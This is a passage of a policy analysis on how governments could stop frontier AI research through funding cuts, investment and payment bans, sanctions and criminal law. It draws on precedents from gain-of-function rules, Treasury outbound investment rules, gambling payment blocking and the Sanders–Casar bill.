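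The federal limits slowed the field for a few years and then led California to spend more on it than the federal government had. They probably also increased public support there, where the campaign could present the measure as a way round Bush's limits. A state could respond to a federal AI funding cut in the same way, since its universities would be asking for help. A federal criminal ban would prevent this, because a state cannot authorise research that federal law forbids.

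### The pause on gain-of-function research

To learn how a virus might evolve, virologists sometimes alter it so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease. Critics of this gain-of-function research fear that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic. In October 2014, after controversial bird-flu experiments and several unrelated laboratory accidents, the White House paused funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses.

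The pause in funding for gain-of-function research affected few projects. NIH's infectious-disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects and contracts that it believed the pause covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). NIH could find these projects easily because it was already funding them. It later exempted some of them, and the pause ended in December 2017 when the health department adopted case-by-case review.

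Officials still had to decide which research the pause covered. In an NIH-funded project at the Wuhan institute, researchers took spike proteins, which help a virus attach to its host, from eight coronaviruses and put them into a bat virus. They showed that the resulting viruses could infect human cells. Critics say the pause should have covered this work, but NIH reportedly concluded that it did not. Defenders point out that the original bat virus could already infect human cells. A funding agency that interprets its own rule may be tempted to protect projects it has already approved.

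Privately funded experiments remained legal during the pause. Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, later estimated that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. The Congressional Research Service warns that funding limits could push work into companies or countries with less strict rules, but there is little public evidence that the paused projects moved. Their researchers probably had few alternatives, since secure laboratories are expensive and there is little commercial demand for a more contagious flu.

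Trump imposed a broader halt in May 2025. According to the University of Maine's *Research Compliance*, NIH said the following month that it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research in certain foreign countries and suspend support elsewhere, including for unfunded collaborations. The White House missed its September deadline for a permanent policy. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay.

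*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, released on 20 July 2026, bars federal funding for work that seeks, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily, if the result could seriously harm society. Researchers must declare in writing whether the policy covers their proposal. If a project unexpectedly becomes dangerous, they must stop and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. An independent board may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is not covered.

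NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept suspended projects on hold until the agency issued guidance and the board was set up. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that implementation was due in mid-November, though one passage of the policy gives agencies until January 2027. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, about half of the 40 projects paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The article quotes Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, as saying the policy could prove too lax or too strict.

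Private research remains the main gap. The US Government policy requires universities that receive federal life-science money to report dangerous work funded by others. It only encourages institutions without such money to adopt similar safeguards, and it states that stopping all such research would require a new statute. Trump had also ordered officials to produce a strategy for research without federal funding by 1 November 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments* criticised officials for missing the deadline. By November 2026 the matter was still with a working group, according to Jones Day (2026).

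### How little frontier AI depends on public money

Public money pays for most pathogen research but very little frontier AI research. By the government's counts, civilian agencies were budgeting roughly $3 billion a year for AI research in the mid-2020s, including projects in which AI was only one part, and the Defense Department was requesting about $1.8 billion more. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in American AI companies at $109 billion in 2024, more than twenty times the two combined. That figure excludes what Google, Meta and other large companies spend from their own revenue, and private spending has grown greatly since. The index also found that companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024.

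Debarment would not change this much. In 2025 the Defense Department awarded OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. These companies would not want to lose the government as a customer, but none of them needs its money to pay for a training run. Most of the stem-cell researchers who lost federal support had to find new sponsors, whereas the leading AI companies already have other funding.

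### What a funding cut would reach

The effect on universities would be much greater. The National Science Foundation provides about four-fifths of the federal money for basic computer science at American universities, so a rider on its budget could reach most of the field. Some of that work matters to frontier companies. In 2022, Stanford researchers supported by several federal agencies published FlashAttention, a method that makes the central calculation in language models faster and reduces the memory it needs. Developers adopted it widely. A grant condition modelled on MIRI's list of restricted fields would exclude such a project. But companies employ many people who work on the same problems, and some professors would find private sponsors, so a funding cut would probably slow algorithmic progress without stopping it.

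Public grants also pay to train people whom companies later hire. Many doctoral students in computer science live on stipends from their supervisors' grants. By 2022, about 70% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada were going into industry, according to the AI Index. Cutting grants would eventually affect companies' recruitment, but a doctorate takes about five years, and companies can train their own staff or recruit abroad. Advocates of a ban who expect superintelligence within a few years would gain little from a shortage of graduates in the 2030s.

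A spending rule could directly stop a very large training run only on publicly owned computers. The Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has more than 37,000 graphics processors. At half their peak 16-bit speed, they could reach the Sanders–Casar bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 16 days, though real training runs are usually less efficient. The Energy Department owns the machine and decides who may use it, so it can refuse a project without going to court.

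Deciding whether to keep funding smaller public facilities is harder. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that the National Science Foundation launched in 2024, gives academics computing power they could not otherwise afford, and some use it to test whether AI systems are safe. If a funding ban closed such programmes, independent researchers would lose much of their ability to check what companies say about their own models, while the companies continued to train them. A narrower condition could keep the safety work, but someone would have to separate it from research that makes models more capable, which is difficult because the same experiment often does both.

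## Prohibiting private investment and blocking payments

Frontier AI companies raise money by selling shares, borrowing, accepting computing credits from cloud providers and charging customers. Some also belong to a larger company and can spend its profits. To cut off private money for banned research, a government would need a different legal tool for nearly every source.

### Where the money comes from

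Share sales are the easiest source of private funding to detect. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank pledged most of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in the round it closed in March 2026. Congress could forbid anyone to buy new shares in a company that does banned research, and large investors would probably obey, because sales on that scale involve lawyers, auditors and a register of owners. The company could still spend the money it had raised from earlier sales.

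Bank examiners could enforce a ban on lending, but the borrower is often not the AI company. In October 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital set up a separate company to build a data centre in Louisiana. That company borrowed about $27 billion, and Meta rents the site. A ban on lending only to companies that train models would not cover this kind of deal, while a ban on lending for any data centre would block many lawful projects.

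Cloud credits don't pass through a bank. Microsoft provided part of its early investment in OpenAI as time on its own computers. The law would have to define financing to include computing services. Otherwise, cloud providers could give AI researchers free computing time that others are barred from paying for.

A government could cut off an AI company's customer revenue by ordering banks and card networks to refuse payments to it. Most of those payments are for a lawful chatbot or coding tool, so the order would punish customers for research they know nothing about. It makes more sense as a penalty for a company that has already broken the law.

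The hardest funding to block is a parent company's own cash. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, can pay for DeepMind's research without any outside funding. Only a rule on how a company may use its own money would affect this spending.

### Paying for research out of revenue

A ban on outside investment does not stop a company from paying for research out of its sales, and training runs cost less than people might expect from headlines about AI spending. At half its peak 16-bit speed, an Nvidia H100 chip would need about 5.6 million hours to perform 10²⁵ operations, the Sanders–Casar bill's threshold. If chips rent for $2 to $3 an hour, the run would cost $11 million to $17 million, not counting salaries and failed experiments.

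Axios reported that OpenAI's current sales are almost $70 billion a year (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026). The figure comes from unnamed sources and could be too high. If it is right, OpenAI takes in enough to pay for such a run about every two hours, and enough for a run a hundred times larger in about a week.

OpenAI's revenue also has to pay for staff, serving customers and its contracts for new data centres. Without investors, the company would have to cut its expansion plans, perhaps severely. But management would choose what to cut, and it might well keep funding the banned research and drop something else.

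The largest technology companies need investors even less. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, the four companies planned to spend 77% more on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2026 than in 2025. Much of this spending serves ordinary cloud customers, and the companies have borrowed to fund some of it. But Alphabet's operations generated about $165 billion in cash in 2025, so it could fund Google DeepMind for years without selling shares.

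An investment ban would do far more damage to a company with no customers than to one with revenue. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 but had no product on sale. Under a ban, it would have to operate on the money it had already raised. The ban would therefore tend to remove new competitors and leave the biggest developers in place.

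For these reasons, a law that works through money must also forbid companies to spend their own funds on the banned work, whatever the source of those funds. The MIRI draft's rule against funding banned research binds only governments. Article VIII, as presented in *If Anyone Builds It*, also requires each government to stop companies and individuals from doing such research, but lets the government decide whether to do so by restricting spending.

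The American bill's penalties for circumvention might cover a finance director who hides a forbidden training run in the customer service budget, though the summary by Sanders and Casar contains no separate rule on spending. Such a rule would be close to a ban on the research itself. To enforce it, a prosecutor would have to prove what the company's computers were doing, and could not do so from bank statements.

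### American rules on investing in Chinese AI

The United States already restricts some private investment in AI, but only in companies with ties to certain foreign countries. It does so through outbound investment rules, which limit what a country's own investors may fund abroad. President Joe Biden ordered the programme in August 2023, and the Treasury's rule took effect on 2 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) notes that the Treasury does not review deals one by one, so investors have to work out for themselves whether a deal is legal.

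The rule applies to American citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under American law and anyone in the United States. An American company must also report certain deals by foreign companies it controls, and take "all reasonable steps" to prevent prohibited ones.

The 2025 rule covers businesses with specified ties to mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. It applies when an American buys a stake in one, forms a joint venture, builds new operations in China or makes a loan that carries some ownership rights. It exempts publicly traded shares and investments of up to $2 million as a passive partner in a fund.

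What the target develops determines whether the deal is prohibited. Pillsbury's *Prohibited and Notifiable Transactions* sets out the tests for AI:

- Americans may not invest if the company develops a system exclusively for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or intends it for such use. They also may not invest if it trains a system with more than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ when the data is mainly biological sequences.
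- Americans may invest but must notify the Treasury if training took more than 10²³ operations, if the system is designed for a military or surveillance use without being exclusive to it, or if the company intends it for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots.
- Other AI investments fall outside the programme.

Investors generally have 30 days after closing a deal to send the notification. The Treasury can void a prohibited deal or force the investor to sell. It can also impose a civil penalty of $377,700 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under The Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). Wilful violations also carry criminal penalties of up to $1 million in fines and 20 years in prison, according to the text of the regulations on CustomsMobile.

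The Treasury announced its first penalty under the programme on 7 October 2026. It fined Amidi, the parent company of the Silicon Valley start-up investor Plug and Play, $200,000 for failing to report that a Chinese fund it controlled had invested $92,478 in a Shanghai robotics company. National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) notes that the investment itself was apparently legal. Legal 500's *Treasury’s First Outbound Investment Penalty* (2026) infers that the deal had to be reported because the Shanghai company builds AI to control robots.

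The Treasury found the deal through its own monitoring, which is encouraging for enforcement because the transaction was very small and made by a foreign subsidiary. But the case concerned missing paperwork, so it does not show how well the programme would work against an investor who deliberately hid a prohibited deal. National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the Treasury received only about 100 notifications in the first 21 months. American venture investment in China had collapsed before the rule took effect, so the low number could reflect obedience, evasion or a lack of interest.

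### Why the Treasury wants to drop its compute threshold

In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act. The Act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to the programme's list of countries. Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) predicts that these additions will have little effect, because other restrictions already cover investment there. The Act's provisions last seven years.

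Congress also authorised $150 million a year for the Treasury for two fiscal years. Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025) suggests that the Treasury will therefore have significant resources for enforcement, and compares the sum with the roughly $45 million budget of the committee that reviews foreign purchases of American companies. But the authorisation only sets a maximum, and Congress has to appropriate the money separately.

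The Treasury proposed new regulations under the Act on 22 October 2026. They would forbid covered investments in any company with the relevant foreign ties that develops any AI system, however small. National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) explains that the proposal uses the term "super intelligence" for all AI because an executive order in September directed agencies to do so. The ban would therefore cover investments in such companies if they develop delivery robots or customer-service software, or even if they build a product on somebody else's model.

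The proposal would abolish the 10²⁵ threshold, which the Sanders–Casar bill also uses for its pause. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) quotes the Treasury as explaining that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models". The department also found it increasingly difficult to separate military from civilian uses. After less than two years, the Treasury, the only American agency that enforces an AI investment ban, wants to replace its technical tests with a prohibition on the whole field.

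The Treasury can use a broad definition because its rule only prevents Americans from making some investments in a few foreign countries. A domestic financing ban with the same definition would stop investment in most of the American software industry, so it would have to keep some technical test and accept the problems that the Treasury is trying to avoid.

The proposal widens the ban, but National Law Review points out that it drops the criminal penalties and contains only civil ones. Investors with a signed deal could ask the Treasury whether the deal was prohibited, but the answer would not bind the department or a court. The Treasury set a comment deadline of 7 December 2026, and the Act calls for final regulations by March 2027.

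Even the wider rule would leave two ways for American money to reach Chinese developers. The first is the stock market. Americans may buy listed shares as long as they don't obtain special rights over management, and the Chinese AI companies Zhipu and MiniMax listed theirs in Hong Kong in January 2026. The second is through banks, because the Act's definitions, in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4589*, exclude ordinary bank lending and the "processing, clearing, or sending of payments by a bank". Congress wanted to stop investors who bring expertise and connections along with their money, so it had little need to cover banks. A law meant to stop all funding would have to cover them.

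### Senator Hawley's financing ban

In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a stricter bill, S. 321 (the U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025)). Section 5 would forbid Americans to knowingly hold or manage an interest in certain Chinese organisations, or to lend them money. The ban would cover organisations that do AI research, or make products that incorporate such research, if they also assist China's strategy of using civilian resources for military purposes, help develop surveillance capabilities, or are "implicated in human rights abuses".

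Hawley's bill closes some of the gaps in the Treasury's programme. It covers indirect holdings through any chain of ownership, as well as derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on another asset. It does not exempt listed shares. The bill prohibits holding an interest as well as buying one, so investors would have a year after enactment to sell. Even a pension fund that owned a Chinese technology company through an index would have to check whether the ban covered that company.

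Violators of the bill's financing ban would face the same penalties as people who break emergency sanctions, including up to 20 years in prison if they acted wilfully. McGuireWoods' *Hawley Proposes Bill Limiting American and Chinese Interaction on AI* (2025) says the bill's fines of up to $100 million for companies and $1 million for individuals also apply to the financing ban. The bill's text instead attaches those fines to conducting AI research in China or with Chinese organisations, an offence that also carries the loss of federal contracts and aid but no prison term. Under the bill, someone could therefore go to prison for lending money to a Chinese AI company but not for helping it do the research.

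Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie (2025), of the University of California, Berkeley, object in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill's definition of AI covers practically all software, since it includes any process that uses computation to determine outcomes. They add that the ban on holding interests would end the work of American companies' own laboratories in China, such as Microsoft Research Asia. This second objection is overstated, because the financing ban applies only to organisations that meet one of the three extra conditions. But "implicated" is vague, so a cautious company might close its laboratory anyway.

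They also doubt that the government could enforce the bill, because the federal teams that would monitor compliance in technology hubs are "threadbare". The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and has not become law. Its financing ban would not restrict American developers or their investors.

### Emergency powers and their limits

Biden created the outbound investment programme under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the president block or prohibit transactions after declaring a national emergency. IEEPA is the fastest way for a president to cut off money because he need not wait for Congress. But the threat behind the emergency must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and the transaction must involve a foreign country's or foreign national's interest in property. The U.S. Treasury could cite a declared emergency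 over sensitive technologies in China for its 2025 rule.

The same law would be much harder to use against an American company that trains a model in Texas with American money. A president might point to the company's foreign shareholders, because sanctions regulations define a foreign interest very broadly. OpenAI's shareholders, for example, include the Japanese company SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX. The president would still need to cite a threat from abroad, perhaps the risk that foreign spies would steal the finished model. Judges rarely second-guess a declaration of emergency, so even a weak argument could hold up a deal for months.

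The Supreme Court recently narrowed the president's emergency powers in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), holding 6–3 that his power to "regulate" imports under IEEPA does not include imposing tariffs. The decision did not affect his power to freeze assets and prohibit transactions, which the statute expressly grants. But the Court would probably also reject the argument that "regulate" allows him to impose a licensing system on American AI companies.

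IEEPA also bars the president from restricting the import or export of informational materials, whatever their format. Congress added the exemption in 1988 to protect books, films and similar works, and widened it in 1994. In 2020 federal judges relied on it when they blocked the Trump administration's first attempt to ban TikTok. Congress later passed a separate statute on the app, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025).

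A published paper on training methods almost certainly falls within the exemption, and the files of a downloadable model may too. But the Treasury's sanctions regulations generally do not extend the exemption to works that do not yet exist, so a president could probably bar Americans from paying a foreign laboratory to train its next model, even if he could not stop them from reading about it afterwards.

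Congress can let the president use IEEPA's powers without requiring him to declare an emergency. Hawley's bill, for example, would let him use some of them to enforce the financing ban, and nothing in it requires a declaration first. Similarly, Latham & Watkins note that the COINS Act lets the president sanction certain people and companies connected to China that knowingly have "significant operations" in the country's defence or surveillance sectors. For a domestic ban, Congress could copy IEEPA's penalties, but it would have to write its own prohibition, because IEEPA's powers concern foreign interests.

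### Divestment from cluster-munition makers

Several countries have tried to restrict cluster munitions by forbidding investment in their makers. These weapons scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many of the bombs don't explode on landing but can still go off when a civilian finds them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions forbids its members to assist in making them but does not mention investment. Belgium had already banned investment in producers in 2007, and about ten other countries, including Ireland, New Zealand and Switzerland, followed. Since 2013, Dutch law has forbidden financial institutions to lend to producers or buy their shares, with an exception for funds that track an index in which a producer accounts for less than 5%.

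The Dutch peace group PAX counted 166 financial institutions with a total of $31 billion invested in producers of cluster munitions in 2017, and 88 with about $9 billion the following year. Most of the fall occurred because two large American companies, Textron and Orbital ATK, left the group's list of producers. Textron had announced in 2016 that it would stop making the weapons, and blamed falling orders and the difficulty of getting political approval for foreign sales. The stigma that investors helped to create may have contributed, but Textron did not say it was short of capital. The seven remaining producers were in Brazil, China, India and South Korea, none of which had joined the convention banning the weapons.

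Textron could stop making cluster munitions with little loss because they were a small part of its business, which also included aircraft and helicopters. A frontier AI company would have to give up its main business. Its investors would also find it harder to tell whether it had done so, since a forbidden training run looks much like a lawful one from outside. The precedent still shows that governments can make banks and pension funds sell their holdings, at least when the companies are easy to identify and do not dominate the stock market.

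### Making banks block gambling payments

The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 gave banks a more active role in enforcement. Foreign websites were taking bets from Americans, and US authorities could not reach the companies or their servers. The Act made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, for a gambling business to accept payments for illegal bets. It also required regulators to make banks, card networks and other payment companies adopt procedures for identifying and blocking those payments.

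Banks objected that they could not tell an illegal bet from a legal one, because legality depends on state as well as federal law. The regulators declined to compile a list of illegal operators. Instead, they let banks check new business customers when they opened an account, and let card networks rely on the code that identifies a merchant's line of business. The government postponed full compliance until June 2010, nearly four years after the law passed.

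The law had an immediate effect on publicly traded companies. PartyGaming, a poker company listed on the London Stock Exchange, lost more than half its share value in one day when Congress passed the bill, and it left the American market as soon as the Act became law. PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker, which had no public shareholders, stayed and took many of PartyGaming's customers.

In April 2011 federal prosecutors charged eleven people connected with PokerStars, Full Tilt and a third site. According to the indictment, payment processors had created sham online shops that supposedly sold jewellery and golf balls, to make bets look like ordinary purchases. The prosecutors also alleged that some of the defendants had arranged a $10 million investment in a small Utah bank in exchange for its help. The leading sites then stopped taking American players' money, and in 2012 PokerStars agreed to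 pay $731 million to settle a related civil case without admitting wrongdoing. The American Gaming Association estimated that Americans still spent nearly $3 billion at offshore gambling sites that year.

Payment blocking thus made illegal gambling less convenient and drove out the more respectable companies, but it took criminal charges to remove the biggest operators that stayed. Banks could notice an AI developer's payments more easily than a poker site's, because a poker site needs millions of small deposits from the public, while a large training run may depend on a few very large payments to a cloud provider or chip supplier. But a bank could not tell what those payments were for, since an invoice for five million chip-hours is the same whether the chips trained a new model or answered customers' questions. The cloud provider knows far more about how the chips are used and would probably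 make a better enforcer.

### Weapons finance and secondary sanctions

Banks also look for payments that support nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In 2004 the United Nations Security Council required all states to ban the financing of such weapons for terrorists and other non-state groups. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, later told countries to assess their exposure to this kind of financing and to freeze the assets of people and organisations that the Security Council lists for their role in weapons programmes.

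Few countries do this well. FATF reported in June 2025 that only 16% of the countries it and its regional partners had assessed were substantially or highly effective. North Korea, the best-known target, has also obtained money outside the banking system. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. A private AI laboratory would probably not steal cryptocurrency, but it could accept some from a wealthy supporter.

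An investor can stay hidden for years. GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture firm that invests in AI and robotics, raised $20 million from the Russian billionaire Suleiman Kerimov in 2016. Mondaq's *OFAC Imposes Largest-Ever Penalty On Nonbank Financial Institution* recounts that his nephew arranged for the money to pass through a Guernsey entity into a Delaware trust. The United States sanctioned Kerimov in April 2018, but the firm continued to manage his stake. Officials did not learn of a planned transfer of the shares until 2021, and the firm then took more than two years to comply fully with their subpoena.

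In June 2025 the Treasury fined the venture capital firm GVA about $216 million for violating Russia sanctions, the maximum the law allowed and more than ten times the original investment. In *OFAC Hits Venture Capital Firm With Maximum Penalty For Russia Sanctions Violations*, Rhee (2025) expected registered investment advisers to come under full anti-money-laundering rules in January 2026, but the Treasury has since postponed the change to 2028. A ban on financing AI research would depend heavily on these firms, and for now they have weaker duties than banks to check whose money they are investing.

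The United States can also pressure foreign banks through secondary sanctions, which penalise foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned party even when the deal takes place entirely abroad. The usual threat is to cut the bank off from the American financial system. Most international banks need dollars far more than they need any single customer, so the threat alone often works. In December 2023 President Biden threatened banks that supported Russia's military industry, and several large Chinese banks began refusing payments from Russian customers. In March 2024 Chinese exports to Russia fell below the previous year's level for the first time since 2022.

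Trade did not stop, because Russian buyers turned to middlemen and to smaller Chinese banks with little American business. Similarly, after the United States cut off China's Bank of Kunlun in 2012, the bank kept handling oil payments for Iran because it had hardly any American business to lose. A government that wanted to finance a secret AI project could similarly set aside a bank to handle the payments.

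Secondary sanctions should therefore be more useful against a private laboratory in a country that trades heavily with the United States than against a state programme. They could also provoke allies. European Union law forbids EU companies to comply with certain American sanctions, and the EU could extend that law if the United States tried to stop AI research that was legal in Europe.

### One company's budget under each tool

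Suppose an American company plans to spend $8 billion next year on research that a new law would ban. It expects $10 billion in sales and $8 billion in other costs, which leaves $2 billion for the research. Investors will provide $4 billion by buying shares, including $1 billion from a fund in Abu Dhabi. Banks will lend another $1 billion, and a cloud provider will give $1 billion in credits. The table shows what each tool would do if the government used it alone and nobody evaded it.

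| Tool | Money the company loses | Money left for the research |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound investment rules | None, because the company is American | $8 billion |
| Emergency sanctions on the Abu Dhabi fund | $1 billion | $7 billion |
| Ban on investing and lending | $5 billion | $3 billion |
| Ban on investing, lending and cloud credits | $6 billion | $2 billion |
| Blocking of all customer payments | $10 billion in sales | Probably none, because the company might not survive |
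| Ban on spending for the research | None | None that it can legally use |

If sanctions removed the Abu Dhabi fund, another investor would probably take its place. The broadest investment ban would cut the research budget by three-quarters, which would hurt a company trying to keep up with richer rivals. But with the remaining $2 billion, the company could rent enough chips for more than 100 training runs at the bill's threshold. It could also raise prices, lay off some of its sales staff, or sell itself to a larger company with plenty of cash.

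Blocking customer payments would be far more destructive. The company would lose its lawful business along with the forbidden one, and hospitals or software firms that relied on its products would have to replace them at short notice. If the government threatened this only after a warning, most companies would presumably give up the research before it blocked any payments.

Under the spending ban, the company could keep its investors and customers as long as it spent none of their money on banned research. The government could require the finance director to certify this each year, and could make the cloud provider refuse such work. If the company rented its chips, it would have good reason to comply, because the provider could check how it used them. If it owned them, it could serve customers during the day and train a banned model at night, and the only extra payment might be a somewhat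 larger electricity bill.

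## Making AI research a crime

Blocking bank payments would not stop a company from training a banned model on chips it already owns. To punish the people responsible, Congress would have to create a criminal offence that defines the forbidden act, the state of mind required for guilt, and who else shares the blame.

### The act and the state of mind

The Sanders–Casar bill forbids much more than building superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill makes it an offence to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", and internal use by a company counts as deployment. The bill defines such a characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, starting with the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.

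Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw systems that companies already have. The sponsors' press release describes today's models as able to automate research and hack into computers, two traits the bill lists. The bill also covers possession, so anyone who had downloaded a capable model and left it on a hard drive might be breaking the law. Congress could avoid this by giving owners time to delete such models.

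Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thinks might attract some Republicans. When an interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed to the September bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

American criminal law distinguishes several states of mind. People act knowingly if they are aware of the facts that make their conduct a crime, and in most federal offences they act wilfully if they also know that it is illegal. They act recklessly if they see a serious and unjustified risk and take it anyway. Under the American bill, people can be sent to prison even if they were only reckless.

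The choice between requiring knowledge and requiring recklessness matters in AI because developers often don't know what a system will be able to do. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove that a man knew his rifle could fire automatically, not merely that he owned it. By analogy, if an AI offence required knowledge, prosecutors would have to prove that the developer knew about the forbidden capability, which developers usually discover by testing the system. Under a recklessness standard, they would only have to prove that the developer saw a serious chance that the system would have it. They could find evidence of this in the company's forecasts and safety reports.

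Requiring prosecutors to prove that developers knew what their models could do could discourage companies from testing them. Courts treat people who deliberately avoid learning an obvious fact as if they knew it, but proving that someone chose not to run a test is harder than showing a jury the results of one. Congress could reduce the problem by making tests compulsory. A compute threshold mostly avoids it, because developers know the size of a training run in advance.

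The offence also needs exemptions. Government inspectors and expert witnesses have to handle forbidden systems, and some safety researchers build small models with dangerous traits to study them. A general exemption for safety research would be easy to abuse, because every frontier company does some. It would be safer to exempt only safety projects that the regulator has approved beforehand.

### Attempt, conspiracy and assistance

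Federal law has no general crime of attempt, so Congress has to add attempt to each offence. In their summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar promise penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" it. Prosecutors would normally have to prove that the defendant intended to commit the crime and took a substantial step towards it, such as starting a training run.

A charge of attempt generally requires proof of intent, even when recklessness is enough for the completed crime. Prosecutors who charge a developer before a system shows a forbidden capability would therefore probably have to prove that the developer wanted it to have that capability. They could rely on recklessness only once the dangerous system exists, which is later than supporters of a ban want the state to act.

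Senator Hawley's bill on Chinese AI avoids this difficulty by making the activity itself the crime. Under the U.S. Senate text, Americans may not "intentionally conduct" AI research in China or with certain Chinese organisations. The bill defines research as "systematic study directed toward fuller scientific knowledge", so the offence is complete as soon as the work begins, whatever it produces. The bill also covers attempts, conspiracies and assistance, and separately forbids transferring information about such research. A domestic ban could copy this structure for a list of forbidden fields, but it would also cover many harmless experiments.

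A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime. Under the general federal statute, prosecutors must also show that at least one member took some step to carry it out, which could include ordering chips. The maximum sentence is five years. Someone who helps with a federal crime can receive the same punishment as the person who commits it, but only if they knew about the crime in advance and intended to help.

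### Who could face charges

Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion text fragments while the American bill's pause is in force. The usual formula gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20% above the threshold.

Prosecutors could easily show which engineer started the run. Its configuration file would record the model's size, and the experiment log would show the start time and the user's name. Messages might show that the engineer knew about the limit. But Tom's Guide describes the prison penalty as applying to "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals", which seems to leave out ordinary employees. Prosecutors could still try to charge the engineer with helping the decision-makers. The defence would answer that Congress had left employees out on purpose. In *Gebardi v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a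 woman charged with conspiring to break a law that punished only the man.

The manager who approved the run would have signed a request for chips. To convict the chief executive, prosecutors would look for board papers, budgets or briefings that mentioned the model's size. A chief executive who never received any of these would have a good defence under the bill, unless prosecutors could show that he or she deliberately avoided finding out.

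Congress could make that defence harder by holding executives responsible for violations they had the power to prevent, as food and drug law already does. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over food stored in a rat-infested Baltimore warehouse, although he had delegated sanitation to others. His fine was $250. Courts accept this rule for minor offences, but they would probably resist using it to send someone to prison for 20 years.

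An investor who bought new shares could be guilty of funding the work. The evidence would be a pitch document or the minutes of a meeting where the company explained its plans. Someone who buys existing shares on the stock market pays another shareholder rather than the company, so a funding charge would be weak.

If the company had rented Nvidia H100 chips and run them at half their peak speed, the run would have taken about 6.7 million chip-hours. The cloud provider's bills would help to prove the scale of the run, but not that the provider knew its purpose. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court let a jury infer that a drug wholesaler had joined a conspiracy, partly because it sold a country doctor far more morphine than his patients could need. A large order is weaker evidence against a cloud provider, because many lawful customers also need millions of chip-hours.

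The company would be the easiest to convict. Under a rule the Supreme Court approved in 1909, a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court went further and let the jury add together what different employees knew. This would help prosecutors if one team knew the size of the model and another knew the amount of data, although other courts have been sceptical of combining knowledge in this way.

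A company also cannot withhold its records by claiming the right against self-incrimination, which belongs only to individuals. An employee who deletes the logs to obstruct a federal investigation can be sentenced to up to 20 years in prison for that alone. Prosecutors would probably offer junior staff leniency in return for testimony against the people in charge, and there may be few of them. A note to *Article IX* of the MIRI draft agreement cites a 2025 interview with David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with an enormous computing budget for a frontier model.

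### Prison terms and the "corporate death penalty"

The sponsors' summary gives a maximum sentence of 20 years for anyone who violates or circumvents either the pause or the permanent bans. The Associated Press reports more cautiously in the Los Angeles Times that violations could carry such a sentence "in some cases". Under the summary's wording, an executive who approved a slightly oversized training run would face the same maximum as one who built a superintelligence. A judge could give the executive who approved the training run a much shorter sentence, but a clearer law would set different maximums for the two offenses.

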